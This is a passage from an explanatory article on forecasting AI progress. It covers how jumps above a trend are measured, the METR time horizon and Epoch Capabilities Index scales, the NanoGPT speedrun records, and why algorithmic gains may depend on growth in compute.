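# Trend extrapolation and discontinuity arguments in forecasting AI progress

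## What counts as a trend and what counts as a jump

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily because AI research produces long series of numbers, such as test scores, prices and the computing power used to train models. Other forecasters expect AI to jump far above any such curve at some point. The disagreement matters because a jump could give one company or government a far stronger system than anyone else has, with little warning. Without a jump, somewhat weaker systems will come before any very powerful one, and people will have had a chance to see how the weaker systems behave.

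One argument for extrapolating past AI progress on some measure assumes that there are many separate ways to improve the measure, that many people are trying, and that they tend to make the best improvements first. If so, each advance is one of many and usually smaller than those before it, so a measure that people care about should climb steadily. To check this against history, a forecaster must first decide what a trend is and how far above it a new result must land to count as a break.

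### Sizing a jump in years

A metric is a quantity that people use to track progress, such as cost per unit or the rating of the best chess program. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts uses the word "discontinuity" only for a particular advance that pushes a metric substantially above the level expected from past progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person in all areas.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. For example, the best chess program's rating rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at earlier rates.

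AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a worked example with round numbers. Five years ago a metric stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate would have taken 100 years. Five years really did go by, so the development came 95 years early, and that is the size of the discontinuity. As a formula:

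size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

Because of the subtraction at the end, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in one step. The same goes for an AI company that withholds its work for a year and then releases a model exactly one year of expected progress ahead of its last. The release returns the metric to its trend, though it may feel like a leap to users.

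Many AI metrics grow exponentially, so jumps in them are measured in doublings. Suppose a metric doubles every 4 months, and a model released 2 months after its predecessor scores 8 times as high. That is three doublings, when 2 months of ordinary progress would have produced half a doubling. The extra 2.5 doublings would ordinarily take 10 months, so the discontinuity is 10 months.

size = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ last value) − time since the last value

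That formula multiplies by the doubling time, so the same eightfold gain represents fewer years of progress on a faster trend. The last column below uses the formula in reverse to give the factor by which a new result would have to exceed the trend to be ten years early.

| The metric doubles every | An eightfold gain after two months is early by | Factor above trend for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
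| 4 months | 10 months | about 1 billion |
| 1 year | 2 years 10 months | about 1,000 |
| 2 years | 5 years 10 months | 32 |
| 10 years | 29 years 10 months | 2 |

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it represents at least a hundred. Those cut-offs suit ships and bridges, but they are close to useless for a metric that doubles every four months. If an advance multiplied such a metric by a million overnight, that would be about 20 doublings, or 80 months of progress, which is still less than ten years. For AI, it makes more sense to state a jump in months and include the multiple.

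Estimating the past rate of progress takes judgement. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless the data clearly show otherwise, and favours exponential when in doubt. It uses the average rate between two data points instead of a line of best fit, and it reconsiders the trend at every new point. If a series is flat from 1900 to 1967 and then becomes steep, a researcher measuring the size of a 1992 advance may use only the rate since 1967. AI Impacts keeps the old rate after one surprising jump, but after two in a row it treats the faster pace as a new trend. Whether a third fast step counts as a jump therefore depends on how many surprising jumps the researcher requires before adopting a new trend.

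Whether a data point counts as a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship much bigger than any before it. The ship came about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, against a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than any exponential. Partly for this reason, AI Impacts uses a separate label, "robust", for cases where a researcher judged the earlier trend well enough formed for the new point to fall clearly outside it. Missing a trend fitted to a few scattered data points is only weak evidence of a jump.

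### Jumps, slopes and speed

People who argue about "sudden" AI progress may mean different things. A jump in level is a one-time rise above the trend, after which the metric may continue at its old pace. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. The two can occur together. In 1987, the superconductor YBCO raised the record superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress at once, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Either can also occur without the other, at least in principle, and they cause different errors in a forecast.

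If the metric that doubles every 4 months jumps once by 2.5 doublings, a forecast that continues the old curve will be too low by a factor of about 5.7, and will stay too low by that factor. If the doubling time instead shortens from 4 months to 3, the forecast will be off by one doubling after a year, a factor of 2 that may look like noise. After two and a half years the error will be 2.5 doublings, as large as the error from the jump, and it will keep growing. A change of slope can therefore harm a long-range forecast more than a jump does, even though it is less noticeable at first. When a single high result first appears, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the metric has jumped or started growing faster.

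Progress can also be very fast without a discontinuity. Hyperbolic growth is the clearest example. Suppose a metric is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is a fixed date in the future. The metric follows one smooth formula and doubles each time the remaining time halves. With eight years left, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that two, then one, then six months. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling will take as long as the last will predict the next one too late, first by two years, then by one year, then by six months. AI Impacts makes the same point about a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so this would not strictly be a discontinuity, but if the pace rose far enough and quickly enough, the people living through it would experience it much like one.

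How fast a metric grows in calendar time is separate from whether it jumps. A metric that doubles every 4 months, with no jump and no change of slope, grows 64-fold in two years, which is sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. Conversely, a true discontinuity might occur in an early, weak technology, decades before anyone has to respond to it.

Imprecise labels have made the dispute harder to follow. The two camps are often called "continuous" and "discontinuous", with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the typical member of the first and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an abrupt leap, as the typical member of the second. The LessWrong post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* objects that the label hides what the camps believe. The "continuous" view allows for very rapid change as long as slightly less rapid change comes first, so "continuous" here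 does not mean slow.

### Which metrics are worth extrapolating

Any technology can be measured in dozens of ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists metrics including the cotton it can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton a worker actually cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injuries. These metrics need not move together. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds cleaned per person per day. It tentatively doubts that there was a large discontinuity in cost relative to the value of cotton cleaned, but allows that there may have been a moderate one.

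It is useful to divide metrics into practical and technical ones. A practical metric is one that users, buyers or funders directly want improved, such as value per dollar. A technical metric tracks one physical or engineering property, such as the brightness of a lamp or the explosive power in a kilogram of material, whether or not anyone wants it for itself. The three-premise argument concerns measures that people care about, so a jump in a technical metric does not refute it, and a smooth trend in one does little to confirm it. AI Impacts sorts its historical trends more finely, separating "features" (good to have, but far from the whole purpose) from "performance proxies" and "value proxies", which are closer to what people want. Of the 38 trends it examined, 24 were features of products or basic technical features, so most of this historical record covers the kinds of metrics to which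 the argument applies least.

AI metrics range from technical ones, such as the computing power behind a model, to practical ones, such as the cost of getting a working program written. Test scores fall somewhere between, since developers try to raise them and customers use them to compare models, but the scores are not what customers buy.

AI Impacts also excludes some metrics, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to some positive number on the first day of production. Because there had been no earlier progress, the formula gives infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every metric that begins at zero has one such jump, and counting them all would swamp the other cases. The harder worry is that a new technology might jump from zero to a high level on something important. AI Impacts answers that anything important would also show up in some broader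 metric with a history. If an AI suddenly had a new trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and people have measured that for a long time. This seems right, but it relies heavily on broad metrics that are hard to measure, and AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked at those properly.

Contrived metrics are also excluded, because adding detail to a metric can nearly always produce a jump. Miles per dollar on a Xootr will be jumpier than miles per dollar on scooters in general, which will be jumpier than miles per dollar across all transport. The last exclusion covers metrics that nobody is trying to improve. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest, without any change in the underlying technology. AI Impacts adds that the number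 would not have jumped if anybody had cared about it, but this comes close to assuming what the three-premise argument is supposed to prove. The exclusion is fair only if the researcher judges how much effort a metric attracts, for example from budgets or the number of firms at work, before checking whether it jumped.

### How the time horizon and the ECI work

Two scales dominate the discussion of AI trends. Both are estimated by fitting a statistical model, unlike a ship's tonnage, which can be measured directly.

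METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, developed the time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI then attempts every task, normally six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

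Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the curve METR originally used. With *p* for the chance of success and *t* for the human time:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. α rises with the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For example, if we make up the values α = 4.2 and β = 0.7 and measure time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The same curve gives the AI about an 80% chance on a 16-minute task and about 20% on a 256-minute task. The equation does not include a model's release date, so any regular growth in the horizon over the years is an empirical finding.

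The horizon measures task length by how long humans take, and an AI usually works several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also imprecise. The people METR timed were as new to each task as a new hire would be, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

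The scale is weakest at its upper end. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 took a person eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. An apparent jump past the longest well-tested tasks may reflect a shortage of hard ones as much as a change in the model.

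Equal multiples of the time horizon can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A new model that crossed this flat stretch in one release would show a large jump on the chart after a fairly modest improvement.

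The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, is informative only for a few years or even months. Before that every model fails it, and afterwards every model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much the more capable. Their remedy is to stitch many benchmarks together. Two models that never sat the same test can still meet on one scale if other models link their tests. The equation is:

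score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope specific to the benchmark (unrelated to METR's α). The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes simultaneously to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models have too few links to the rest.

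Epoch AI now runs a version of this with regularly updated data and, according to its *Methodology*, uses Bayesian modelling to attach a range of uncertainty to each estimate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, reports that Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and takes the best result when a model has several on one benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and that only differences between models are meaningful.

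Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model can hide differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A jump confined to one skill could therefore largely vanish in the average.

The two scales are closely related, though they look very different on a chart. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and Epoch AI equated a gain of 5 ECI points with roughly one doubling of the horizon when it launched the index. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that the two charts are essentially the same one with the vertical axis stretched, and that neither axis measures capability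 itself. Going from 27% to 88% on a benchmark counts as three times the gain of going from 27% to 50% only because the S-shaped curve is assumed, and other curves fit the data about as well. On Lewis's view, whether a new model looks like "a big leap" therefore depends on the choice of axis.

Measuring jumps in time partly answers this objection, because rescaling the axis changes the trend and the jump by the same factor. Under the launch-time conversion, an eightfold gain in the horizon equals 15 ECI points. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, the ECI gains 5 points in the same 4 months, so this gain would take 12 months on trend. A model that achieves it two months after its predecessor is 10 months early on either chart.

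The axis does influence which curve a forecaster finds natural to draw. Suppose the horizon had gone from one hour to two in the past four months, and the new model reached 16 hours. A forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the hours, adding one hour every four months, would put that model 54 months ahead of schedule.

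## Why many small improvements add up to steady progress

The argument for extrapolating assumes that people can improve a metric in many separate ways. If each improvement is small and they arrive independently, lucky finds and disappointments tend to cancel out, and a year's total is close to the average. For the same reason, an insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses can predict next year's total claims quite well, even though it can't predict which houses will burn down.

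AI research does not obviously work like this. In *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that machine learning has had relatively few meaningful advances. Each should have produced a spike, yet performance in the areas that attract the most work has risen at about the same rate from year to year. Greenblatt still counts progress as smooth if the rate drifts gradually. He suggests several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

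Progress may be steady because the system has many parts and people work on all of them at once, as engineers do on an aircraft. Complicated machines should then improve more smoothly than simple ones. Greenblatt doubts that current AI models have enough such parts, because their designs are fairly uniform. The equipment and software for training them have many more, including chips, low-level code, ways of splitting work among processors, and a long list of settings to tune. If this explanation is right, the cost of training should fall smoothly, and AI should improve smoothly as long as a shortage of computing power is the main thing limiting it.

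The number of discoveries may matter more than the parts they improve. If a field makes many discoveries a year and each has little impact, its progress will be smooth even if they all concern the same component. A list of the individual advances should then contain no very large ones. A commenter under Greenblatt's post finds this explanation the most convincing, and adds that progress gets steadier as more people search, since each has a roughly independent chance of finding something.

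Greenblatt also suggests that discoveries may simply reflect what researchers know. People learn at a fairly stable rate, so a field's knowledge grows steadily and its results follow. On this view, progress should be steady even where one bottleneck holds everyone up. Greenblatt offers mathematics as a possible example, but concedes that the idea is very hard to test. Some other underlying quantity could play the same role. In AI, an obvious candidate is compute, the amount of computation developers use to train a model, which has grown at a regular pace for years.

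### How averaging works, and how it fails

Speed-ups multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. Suppose improvements arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ a year. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting independent events such as calls to a switchboard. Suppose also that the size of each improvement, in logarithms, is an independent draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The year's expected gain is λμ and its variance is λ(μ² + σ²). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and writing cv for σ/μ, gives the relative spread of a year's progress:

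relative spread = √((1 + cv²) ÷ λ)

The 1 comes from random variation in the number of improvements, and cv² from random variation in their size. If all gains are equal, cv is zero, so a field that averages 100 improvements a year has a relative spread of 10%, and a field that averages 4 has one of 50%. The slower field would have no improvements in about one year in 55.

| Improvements a year | Equal gains (cv = 0) | Uneven gains (cv = 1) | Very uneven gains (cv = 3) |
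|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 71% | 158% |
| 25 | 20% | 28% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% | 10% |

The spread also shrinks over longer periods, so the same field can look erratic from month to month but steady when plotted by decade. A hundred equal improvements a year means about eight a month, which gives a monthly spread of 35%. Over a decade, the spread is only 3%.

A discontinuity is a single advance, so the spread in yearly progress does not determine how likely one is. In a field with λ improvements a year, the average improvement supplies 1/λ years of progress, so an advance that supplies ten years' worth must be 10 × λ times as large as the average. That is 1,000 times the average in a field with 100 improvements a year, but only 40 times in a field with 4. Having many improvements therefore makes big jumps harder to produce, provided that no advance a thousand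 times the usual size remains to be discovered.

Research progress can be uneven if one improvement matters more than all the others, or if many improvements depend on the same thing. An insurer runs similar risks when it covers one building that is worth more than all the others, or houses that all stand on the same flood plain.

Progress is less steady when it depends partly on rare, enormous discoveries. Suppose a hundred small improvements a year together add one unit of progress, and about once a decade a single discovery adds ten. Over the long run, the small improvements and the large discoveries contribute equally. But the relative spread of a year's progress (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is 158%, against 10% for the small improvements alone, and making the small improvements more numerous hardly reduces it. If the chance of a gain larger than *x* falls in proportion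 to *x* to the power −*a*, and *a* is below 2, the variance is infinite and the formula for relative spread no longer applies. If *a* is below 1, the largest gain so far remains a sizeable share of the total however many gains there have been.

The flood plain corresponds to a common cause, such as a funding cut that slows every project in a field at once. Suppose a shared factor with relative spread *s* multiplies all the gains in a year. The spread of the total is then roughly:

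relative spread = √(*s*² + (1 + cv²) ÷ λ)

The relative spread in total yearly progress can never fall below *s*, the relative spread of the factor that all the improvements share. If that factor varies by 30% from year to year, a hundred equal improvements give a spread of 32%, and ten thousand still give 30%. But a shared factor that grows steadily can make progress look smooth even in a field that has had only a handful of real advances.

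### The NanoGPT speedrun

Algorithms in several older fields seem to have improved in small steps. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), cite a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and to form fairly smooth curves on the scale of years, but warned that the estimates probably overstated the speed of progress, partly because problems with fast progress attract more attention.

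The NanoGPT speedrun offers a much more detailed history for language models. It is an open contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.) *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. By late January 2025, twenty successive records had cut that to 2.93 minutes, a 15-fold speed-up. The largest step, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, was only a 1.47-fold speed-up, and it combined four separate changes.

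Measured in logarithms, the gains from these twenty steps have a cv of about 0.84, and the four largest make up half of the total. The formula then gives a relative spread of 29%, about the same as for twelve equal steps. That is reasonably steady, but much less so than the ideal case, where the spread is 10%.

METR (2026) extended the count to March 2026, by which time 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. The average record was less than 5% faster than the one before. METR also graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or moving to a newer software library, together produced a speed-up of about 21 times, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR classed one early record as a breakthrough. It used Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure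 that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, so even an idea that spread through the industry made a modest difference to this metric when it first appeared.

The pace of improvement was uneven even though it came in small steps. Between early October 2024 and late January 2025 the record became 8.5 times faster. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 before falling again. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists twenty steps from 180.8 seconds to 140.7, none of which saved more than 3.6%. A likely reason for the unevenness is that contestants' attention comes and goes, which speeds up or delays many improvements together. The early burst also relied heavily on a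 backlog of published techniques, which contestants can copy much faster than they can discover new ones. METR found that only one of the first twenty records, Muon, rested on an idea invented in the speedrun, while the rest mostly imported or adapted published techniques from elsewhere.

Then in October 2026 Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, almost a sixfold speed-up. The method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or word fragments. This step was larger than all the earlier gains since the start of 2025 combined, and on a logarithmic scale it makes up 30% of the progress since the contest began. It equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace since the end of 2024, or about 16 months at the faster pace since March 2026. Neither figure subtracts the time since the previous record.

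The speedrun therefore jumped despite dozens of contributors and a long run of small steps. How much this matters for AI more broadly depends on whether the trick behind the jump, n-gram hints, also helps larger models. The contest fixes the model's approximate size, the text and the chips, and a metric this specific is likely to jump more than the general cost of training a useful model. Jordan accepts that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at larger scales. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, describes some gains of this sort as hacks that work only at one particular size. If n-gram hints are one of these hacks, the speedrun jumped while the general cost of training a useful model barely changed.

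### A few innovations that grow with compute

The speedrun's main track holds model size nearly fixed, so it can easily miss improvements that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such improvements and found that two may explain most of the recent gains in training efficiency (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). If so, the averaging model fits machine learning much less well than the early speedrun records suggest.

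Compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a new method saves. If the method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old method's performance, its gain is 10. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure piece by piece. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had a gain of less than 2. A newer way of encoding the position of words gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17.

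The improvements also overlapped in their effects. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the change of basic design described below, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured a 7.9-fold gain when it compared the complete old and new systems directly. The team compares the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine does not suit the other parts, so the test would credit the engine with too much of a century of progress in cars. Combining improvements measured one at a time can therefore exaggerate their total effect. The speedrun largely avoids this problem because each record builds on the last.

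A gain of 7.9 is nowhere near 22,000, and rough allowances for better training text and other changes the team could not test bring the total to only about 76. The team's explanation for the rest is scale. Before 2017 the leading design for language models was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes many pieces in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. Every language model has a floor below which its loss cannot fall, because text is never fully predictable. The loss above that floor fell in proportion to the following powers of compute, *C*:

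transformer: *C* to the power −0.093

LSTM: *C* to the power −0.067

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute shows that this seemingly small difference roughly doubles the transformer's advantage each time compute rises tenfold. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between larger models and more training text (the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling) multiplies that by 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two changes together for 88%.

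Those percentages depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. When the team held measured small-scale performance fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two large changes made up most of it throughout. The team's total also falls short of the earlier estimate of 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5, which might include a long tail of small innovations. Even if small innovations supplied that whole factor, the two large changes would account for about 72% of the progress, measured in logarithms. The finding that a few changes dominate is therefore much firmer than any of the multiples. It covers training efficiency up to 2023 and leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering.

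This offers an answer to Greenblatt's puzzle about how a field with few big advances can improve so regularly. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 4.1-fold growth a year for the compute behind notable models. If developers had trained the same transformer design with that much more compute each year, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM would have risen by about 63% a year along a smooth exponential curve, without any new inventions. This figure is for a transformer with mixture of experts, a feature that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models would show a constant twofold advantage.

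A smooth curve for algorithmic efficiency is weak evidence that many small, independent improvements produced it. The curve may be smooth largely because the improvements all depend on compute, which has so far grown steadily. A forecaster who extends the curve is then assuming that compute will keep growing, and having many researchers with good ideas makes the forecast less secure than the averaging model implies. If developers ran short of chips, electricity or money, gains from algorithms would slow at the same time as gains from compute. Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe algorithmic progress as more punctuated than smooth exponential trends suggest.

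### Why a new design need not cause a jump

A new design can replace an old one without a jump in the best available performance. Nobody reached the aeroplane by making small adjustments to a carriage, or the transformer by tuning an LSTM. Even if important technologies come from new lines of work in this way, performance does not have to jump whenever one replaces another.

The reason is that new designs usually start out bad. People tinker with prototypes for years while the established technology stays ahead, and most users switch only when the newcomer becomes slightly better for their purposes. Cars did not descend from horses, but early cars were arguably not much better than horses as a way to get around. At any date *t* the best available performance is:

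best(*t*) = the larger of old(*t*) and new(*t*)

If the performance curves of an old and a new design are both continuous, so is the curve of the best available performance, which follows whichever is higher. Its slope changes abruptly where the two curves cross, but its level does not jump. Suppose the old design doubles in performance every two years, while the new one starts at a tenth of the old one's level and doubles every year. The new design overtakes the old one after about 6.6 years, and the doubling time of the best performance then drops from two years to one.

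The level does jump if the new design first appears when it is already well ahead. In the same example, if its developers kept it secret until the tenth year, it would be 3.2 times as good as the old design when it appeared, a gain that would take about 3.4 years at the old rate. A technology that does nothing useful until it is nearly finished would cause a similar jump.

Transformers mostly followed the gradual pattern. Attention, their core mechanism, had already been improving machine translation for about three years when the transformer arrived in 2017. A chart of language models' prediction scores over time shows no clear jump at that point, though the slope may have become somewhat steeper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave about a 77-fold gain in compute efficiency at 2017 training budgets, which is compatible with this pattern for two reasons. They compare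 the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so the gain includes some of what researchers achieved in between. Loss also responds very weakly to compute. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, 77 times as much compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor.

Researchers adopted transformers when training budgets were still small, so most of the advantage arrived later, as budgets grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which capabilities rise in proportion to the quality of algorithms, but only up to a limit set by the available training compute. In this model, a sudden leap in algorithms has a limited immediate effect, and capabilities catch up as developers accumulate compute.

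Some design changes have brought faster gains. Neural networks began to replace hand-designed translation systems in 2014 and overtook them quickly by the standards of the time. Compute also may not slow progress if developers already have plenty of it when they find a better algorithm. If everyone had still been training LSTMs in 2023, switching to transformers at that year's budgets would have been worth a 352-fold increase in compute, or about four years of growth at the 4.1-fold annual rate. Researchers could overlook such an algorithm for years because they usually test ideas on small models first. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm might even make small models worse and large ones better.

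## Why the largest improvements tend to be found first

The second assumption behind extrapolation is that people tend to make the best improvements first. An algorithm that researchers overlook for years is an exception. If the assumption holds, the big gains on a metric come while the field is young, and those that remain are too small to cause a jump. A comment under Greenblatt's *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* gives two reasons to expect this: people look for high-impact discoveries, and there are more ways to stumble upon them.

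People who choose which ideas to try will tend to find the largest improvements first only if they can tell good ideas from bad ones before trying them. Chance discovery can also favor large improvements, and it requires no foresight. A crude version of a very good idea often still helps, and the benefit shows up even in a careless test, so there are many ways to find it. Suppose the chance of stumbling on an improvement is proportional to its size, and that eight improvements worth 24, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points remain to be found. The largest then has a 40% chance of being found first, compared with 12.5% if all eight were equally easy to find.

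### Choosing from a list of ideas

Now suppose that people know about all eight ideas, that each takes the same amount of work, and that they start with whichever looks best. The estimates in this table are invented, and some are badly wrong.

| Idea | True gain | Estimated gain | Turn by true gain | Turn by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3 | 1st | 6th |
| B | 12 | 10 | 2nd | 2nd |
| C | 8 | 14 | 3rd | 1st |
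| D | 6 | 5 | 4th | 5th |
| E | 4 | 8 | 5th | 3rd |
| F | 3 | 2 | 6th | 7th |
| G | 2 | 6 | 7th | 4th |
| H | 1 | 1 | 8th | 8th |

If the projects are done in order of their true value, largest first, the first five add 54 of the 60 available points and the sixth adds only 3. If they are done in order of estimated value instead, the first five add 8, 12, 4, 2 and 6 points. A forecaster who has watched those five would expect the next project to add about 6 points, but it adds 24.

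How often this happens depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences between ideas. If one idea is truly *r* times as good as another, and the errors in the logarithms of the two estimates are independent and normal with standard deviation ε, then:

chance of ranking the better idea first = Φ(ln *r* ÷ (ε√2))

Assume that errors in people's estimates of an idea's value are lognormally distributed. If estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, people rank the better of two ideas first about 93% of the time when it is ten times better, but only 67% of the time when it is twice as good. So moderate errors mix up the order of ideas of similar value but mostly leave the outstanding ones near the top. In a field with a hundred ordinary ideas, an idea ten times better would on average rank behind seven of them, or behind 24 if estimates were typically off by a factor of 10.

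The order should also depend on how much work each idea takes. It makes sense to start with the ideas that bring the most gain per month of work, which are not always those with the largest total gain. An idea that brings 24 points after 30 months of work yields 0.8 points a month, so a manager would leave it until after every idea that brings 2 points for a month's work. If one team does work on the large idea while others keep adding 2 points a month, the metric will jump by a year's worth of progress when that team finishes. Best-first ordering is therefore a stronger reason to doubt late jumps from ideas that need little work than from ideas that need a lot.

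### Random search makes jumps rarer, not smaller

Progress can slow even if nobody has any idea which improvements are best. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), the economist John Muth explained falling production costs as the result of random search through a fixed set of techniques. In the simplest version, people try one design after another, each with a cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, and keep the cheapest. Each of the first *n* designs is equally likely to be the cheapest, so the chance that the *n*th design sets a new record is 1/*n*.

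McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) work through this case in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. After *n* designs have been tried, the lowest cost averages 1/(*n* + 1), so it roughly halves each time the number of designs doubles. A design that beats the lowest cost so far, called a record, is equally likely to cost anything between zero and that amount, so on average it cuts the cost in half. This is as true of the ten-thousandth design as of the tenth, but records become rarer. On average, the first ten designs include about 2.9 records, the first thousand 7.5 and the first million only 14.4.

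Random search alone thus makes jumps rarer but not smaller. Suppose a field tries 100 designs a year. By its eleventh year, the average cost is falling by only about 9% a year, so a record that halves the cost equals about seven years of progress at that pace, without subtracting the wait since the last record. Diminishing returns are therefore poor evidence that people find the best ideas first, because they also occur in Muth's model, where searchers choose designs at random.

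The constant proportional size of record improvements comes from the assumption about costs near zero. If each design's performance instead follows an exponential distribution, every record beats the last by the same average amount, so the proportional gain shrinks as performance rises. Forecasters rarely know which distribution applies to a field.

Muth counted irregular improvement among the facts that his theory explains, but many industries have smooth experience curves. An experience curve is the regularity that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the number ever made. To get from an irregular search to a smooth curve, Auerswald and colleagues proposed in 2000 that a technology has many components, which people change one at a time and which affect each other's costs. They could only simulate their model. McNerney and colleagues simplified it enough to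 solve it:

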